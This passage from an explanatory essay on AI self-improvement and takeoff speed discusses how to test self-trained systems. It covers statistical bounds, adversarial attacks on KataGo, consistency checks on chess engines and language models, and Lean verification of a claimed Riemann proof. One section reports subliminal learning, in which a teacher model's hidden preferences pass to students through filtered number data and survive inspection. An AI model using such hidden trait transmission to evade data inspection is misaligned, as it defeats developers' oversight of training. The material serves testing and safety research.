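The theorems therefore limit what a self-training loop can guarantee, or what it can do indefinitely without outside help. Takeoff speed depends on how far AI could get in a few years with all the help available, and none of these results sets an upper bound on that.

### What plateaus and blind spots imply for speed

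One reading of the evidence is that AI will advance quickly where checking is easy and slowly elsewhere. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) states this as a law: "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier." The successes of self-training in games, formal mathematics and programming fit it well. AI research matters most for takeoff, and its results vary enormously in how hard they are to check. Measuring whether a change makes a program run faster takes seconds. Finding out whether a training method works at full scale can take an expensive run, and no simple test can establish that a model is trustworthy. Gains in one field can also carry over to another, since Yang found that training in mathematics made models slightly more reliable at physics.

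On a more optimistic reading, the plateaus are engineering problems. Most appeared in small models with simple methods, and researchers have already delayed or reduced several by stopping earlier, changing the algorithm or adding documents. But adding documents makes the loop less self-contained. *MetaRSI / RSI2* recommends reporting what a loop imported as well as what it amplified. A fast takeoff could still rely on imported material if it didn't run out or become too slow to collect.

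Blind spots may not slow progress at all. KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones barely hurt its results in self-play, and it remained far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. An AI system that does research with comparable gaps might produce nearly as much good work as one without them. The speed of progress would then depend on average ability rather than worst-case performance, which would instead affect how safely people could rely on the results.

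In research, unlike in a series of separate games, each result can depend on earlier ones. If 20 results build on one another and each has a 2 percent chance of containing an undetected error, the whole chain has a 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, chance of being sound. People make mistakes too, but other groups using different methods often catch them. Copies of one model may all miss the same error, just as both sides of a self-play game can misjudge the same position. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go, then made an error in one of its own tools, and its score dropped sharply.

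That error was easy to notice because it lowered the score. How much brittleness slows AI research probably depends on how soon mistakes show up in something that researchers measure. A bug that stops a program from training may waste an hour, while a flawed benchmark could misdirect a year of work. None of the experiments on self-play or self-training measured this lost time, so they cannot show whether blind spots would slow a takeoff a lot or hardly at all.

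### When AI does AI research

Training on self-generated data and doing AI research are separate activities, so a plateau in a loop such as R-Zero is weak evidence about how fast AI-assisted research will go. AlphaZero generated all its games but never changed its learning algorithm, while a coding agent might speed up the training of a model that learns entirely from human text. Yang and colleagues envisage systems that combine the two activities, with a model choosing its data, training itself and evaluating the results.

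According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, and Sakana AI has set up a laboratory devoted to it. Anthropic describes three possible futures: AI remains less capable than the best human engineers, AI keeps accelerating software engineering while people stay in control of model research, or AI becomes able to improve itself. Anthropic considers the second most likely.

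Use of AI in research has grown. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. But spending is an input, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

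In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic says it expects Claude to find "compute multipliers" by itself. A fourfold multiplier lets a company train the same model with a quarter of the compute, and two of them together reduce it to a sixteenth. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much harder each multiplier is to find than the last. If each fourfold multiplier takes four times as many experiments to find as the one before, the pace stays constant, because each experiment needs a quarter of the compute. Progress speeds up if it takes only twice as many experiments and slows down if it takes eight times as many.

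AI could write most of the code for a research project without speeding up the research much. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 73 percent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.37 times. Even if coding were instant, the speed-up would be only 1.43 times, because the experiments, decisions and waiting would still take as long as before.

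If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be contributing a lot even if progress only stays on its old trend. A steady trend in capability therefore cannot show how much AI helps, because nobody knows what the trend would have been without it. A laboratory could measure AI's contribution by giving similar research teams the same compute but different access to AI, then comparing how much each team improved a model.

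## How to test a system that trained itself

A self-trained system can have a blind spot that none of its usual scores reveal. Benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary inputs, which it handles well. Its own evaluations share its errors, as when KataGo put its chance of winning above 99 percent while a much weaker opponent was surrounding its stones. And once a system outperforms every human expert, people can't simply grade its answers. Testers can work around each of these problems, but every method misses some failures.

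### What a clean random test proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the failure rate were any higher than this, a clean result would occur less than 5 percent of the time. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Getting below one in a million takes about three million tests.

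The bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble future inputs. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked an ordinary language model to choose an animal 300 times, and it never mentioned owls. Using a slightly more cautious method, the researchers put the true rate of owl answers below 1.3 percent. But the 300 answers came from only 20 prompts. If the answer depends mainly on the prompt, this is closer to 20 tests than to 300, and the bound for new prompts rises to about 14 percent.

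Random tests also don't measure how a system handles inputs that an opponent chooses. An engine that misplays one position in ten million has a 90 percent chance of passing a million random tests, but an opponent who can reach such a position may beat it every time.

### Attacks with a stated budget

To learn how a system handles inputs chosen to make it fail, testers have to find such inputs. They can do this by training an adversary, which requires a frozen copy of the system, a clear definition of failure and a lot of computation. The ring attack on KataGo used an estimated 10 to 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo did.

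A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the testers report how much compute they used. Even testers who use a lot of compute can stop too soon, since the adversary trained against KataGo made its breakthrough only after a long period of little progress.

Testers can also search for starting positions the system handles badly instead of training an opponent. Samvelyan's football search made small changes to the bad positions it had already found and kept any that turned out worse. This method needs a reference player that handles the position better, so it won't reveal a weakness both programs share.

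### Checks that need no right answer

Two answers can contradict each other even when nobody knows which is wrong. Testers therefore look for inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If the system's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks Argentina has a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup. To be consistent, the forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage.

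Chess has several such relations. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning, and neither does swapping the two sides' positions. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation, and making the engine's recommended move should change the evaluation very little.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 random positions without pawns for the first check and 400,000 positions from a game database for each of the others. The engine's evaluations run from −1 (lost) to 1 (won), and the table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount:

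| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Make the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Make the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero.

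Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger. It found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. Stockfish, which evaluates and searches positions differently, also failed all four kinds of check, so such contradictions are not limited to engines modelled on AlphaZero.

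The same approach works on questions with no available answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its opposite. In 10.9 percent of cases, the sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2. Telling the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9 percent, but its answers to reworded questions became less consistent. Training a model to pass one known check may therefore do little to improve its results on others, so testers should keep some checks out of training.

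In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

Consistency checks miss errors that a system makes consistently. An engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. A Go engine that misjudged a ring of stones in the same way from every angle would pass a rotation test.

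Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used board symmetries to test six general language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model evaluated 500 chess positions without pawns, then the same positions rotated 180 degrees. Even for the most consistent model, the two evaluations were within three pawns in value of each other for only 10.6 percent of the pairs. The models often labeled the rotated positions illegal, and 818 of their answers included the false claim that one side had more than one king.

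These results are weak evidence about self-play, and newer models may do much better. Five of the six models also answered without reasoning first. Still, the study shows how an average can hide failures. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap, about 25 pawns, compared with 10 for DeepSeek Chat. But DeepSeek Chat's average covered only 32 of the 500 pairs, because for the rest it refused to give an evaluation or claimed a forced checkmate. It was consistent on only 1.6 percent of all 500 pairs, the worst result of the six models.

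### Whether a model has learned the rules

A model that has learned a game from examples may follow the rules nearly all the time without fully knowing them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested for this in 24 small language models that learned to continue chess games. They call a model sound if it never continues a legal sequence of moves with an illegal move. The models with the most training data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary test games.

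An adversary then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. Against one trained on 10 million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games.

A model trained on 16 million human games did better, making an illegal move in just under 40 percent of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that its moves were steering the games toward positions like those in its training data. When they started games from positions reached by 30 random moves from each player, the model made an illegal move in 86 percent of them.

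Inspecting the model's internal activity was not a reliable alternative. A simple decoder could recover the positions of the pieces from that activity, but in one attack on the model trained on human games, about 80 percent of its illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. The model apparently encoded the positions but did not use them to choose those moves.

The attack requires exact rules and access to the model's move probabilities. It finds illegal moves rather than bad ones, so a sound model could still play terribly. All 24 models learned from recorded or random games, so self-play cannot have caused their failures.

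### Data that training never uses

Testers can keep some human games, problems or environments out of training and test the system on them. Samvelyan trained agents on automatically generated levels, then tested them on human-designed laser-tag levels and Formula 1 tracks. These tests can reveal problems with things that people do but copies of the system don't, such as using a different convention in Hanabi. They are less useful for finding mistakes in situations that people, like copies of the system, rarely create, so a test on human games would probably not have exposed KataGo's weakness with rings.

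Developers can also choose abilities that training must not damage and track a separate score for each, because an overall average can rise even when one ability gets much worse. If nine abilities improve by 3 points each and a tenth falls by 20, the average still rises by 0.7 points. Measuring learnable information gain can show that a loop is running out of new material, but not which abilities are at risk.

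Each of these tests has to be large enough to detect a decline. On a test of 200 questions where the model gets about 80 percent right, the standard error is 2.8 points, so a 3-point drop could easily go unnoticed. If developers use the scores to decide which version of the model to keep, they need a fresh set of questions for the final test, because the version they picked may just have been the luckiest on the old set.

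### Checking the output instead of the system

For some tasks, people can check each answer without trusting the system that produced it. Alpöge released the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But confidence in the proof does not depend on how Claude was trained, or even on whether anyone understands the argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

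The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement had to match the real conjecture. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described formalizing it well before anyone had a proof.
2. The code had to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
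3. The code had to prove the right theorem. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof had to be valid. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out these requirements in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the proof appeared. He warned that AI-written Lean code needs such tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, he says that OpenAI had released Lean code with 290 theorems, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claimed to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary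 from the paper.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the main independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited a different bug in each. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

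*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, along with a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision, so that checker is not entirely independent of the system that helped find the Riemann proof. But the official checker verified the consistency proof, and other people had written several of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, so an error would have had to get past all of them.

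Most fields have nothing comparable to a proof checker. No program can establish that a bail decision is fair, a drug is safe or a research plan is sensible. A forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but often too late for anyone who had to act on it. In Go, the rules determine who won but not which move was the mistake. Checking outputs also takes time that a system may not have if it must act immediately. A valid proof doesn't guarantee that the system's next answer will be right, so people have to check each answer separately.

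### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Another safeguard, inspecting what a model has written before training on it, is not enough because a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal or public figure, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. A second copy, the student, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. A control student trained on numbers from a copy that hadn't been given the instruction.

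In the most striking example, the teacher's instruction was about Donald Trump. The student, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, later named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. Inspecting the teacher's numbers would probably not have revealed this. In a test with a teacher that had a preference for pandas, a simple classifier could barely distinguish its numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50.

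Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers did. But some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and one of the three models tested, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect.

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when they do. According to Vo and colleagues, the original experiments required either a shared base or models that behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues proved that if both models start from the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher's training goal, whatever data it trains on. A model that trains on its own output automatically has the same base as its teacher.

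Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait could survive repeated training. They trained a teacher model to mention owls in every answer about animals. They then trained ten generations, each a fresh copy of the base model trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 percent. These figures come from three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because more of the teacher's output passed the filter, so the figures may not be typical.

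When the researchers removed the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, none of the tenth generation's 180 answers mentioned owls. The 3/n rule would put the rate below 1.7 percent, but restoring the default prompt brought it back to 21.1 percent. Measurements of the models' internal activity still showed signs of the trait without the prompt.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In the paper's experiments, preferences did not transfer when training changed all the parameters, and transfer largely disappeared when the system prompts in training and testing differed. In one setting, a student named wolves 50.4 percent of the time with matching prompts and 12.9 percent with an empty prompt, compared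 with 8.9 percent before training.

This makes subliminal learning less worrying for full-scale training, but doesn't rule out the effect there. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has not published how it fine-tunes them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can transfer, so testing only for the teacher's known trait may miss some changes. A better test would compare the new model with its base on many traits under several system prompts. Developers also need to record which model produced each batch of data, since they may not be able to identify the model from the data.

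### What a claim of robustness should state

The claim that a Go engine is robust is too vague to test on its own. A defensible claim about a hypothetical engine might read: "Attackers could query version 7 as often as they liked but could not see its parameters. They developed adversaries using 20 percent as much compute as it took to train the engine. The best adversary won none of 1,000 games that started from an empty board, with the engine using 4,096 visits per move. The rules of Go determined the winner of every game."

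A critic can challenge the robustness claim by using more compute, accessing the parameters, starting from a different position or giving the engine less thinking time. By the 3/n rule, the true win rate of the best adversary tested against this engine is probably below 0.3 percent, but another adversary might win every game. The claim must also name the engine's version, because further self-training could remove old weaknesses or create new ones.

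The range of inputs to a language model is harder to define than the positions in Go, so a claim should specify the task types, languages, prompt formats and conversation lengths tested. To show how independent the judge was, it should also state who built the judge, whether the judge shares a base model or training data with the system, and whether the system trained on the judge's verdicts. If the judge is another language model, the claim should include the judge's error rate on this system's answers, not just its general accuracy.
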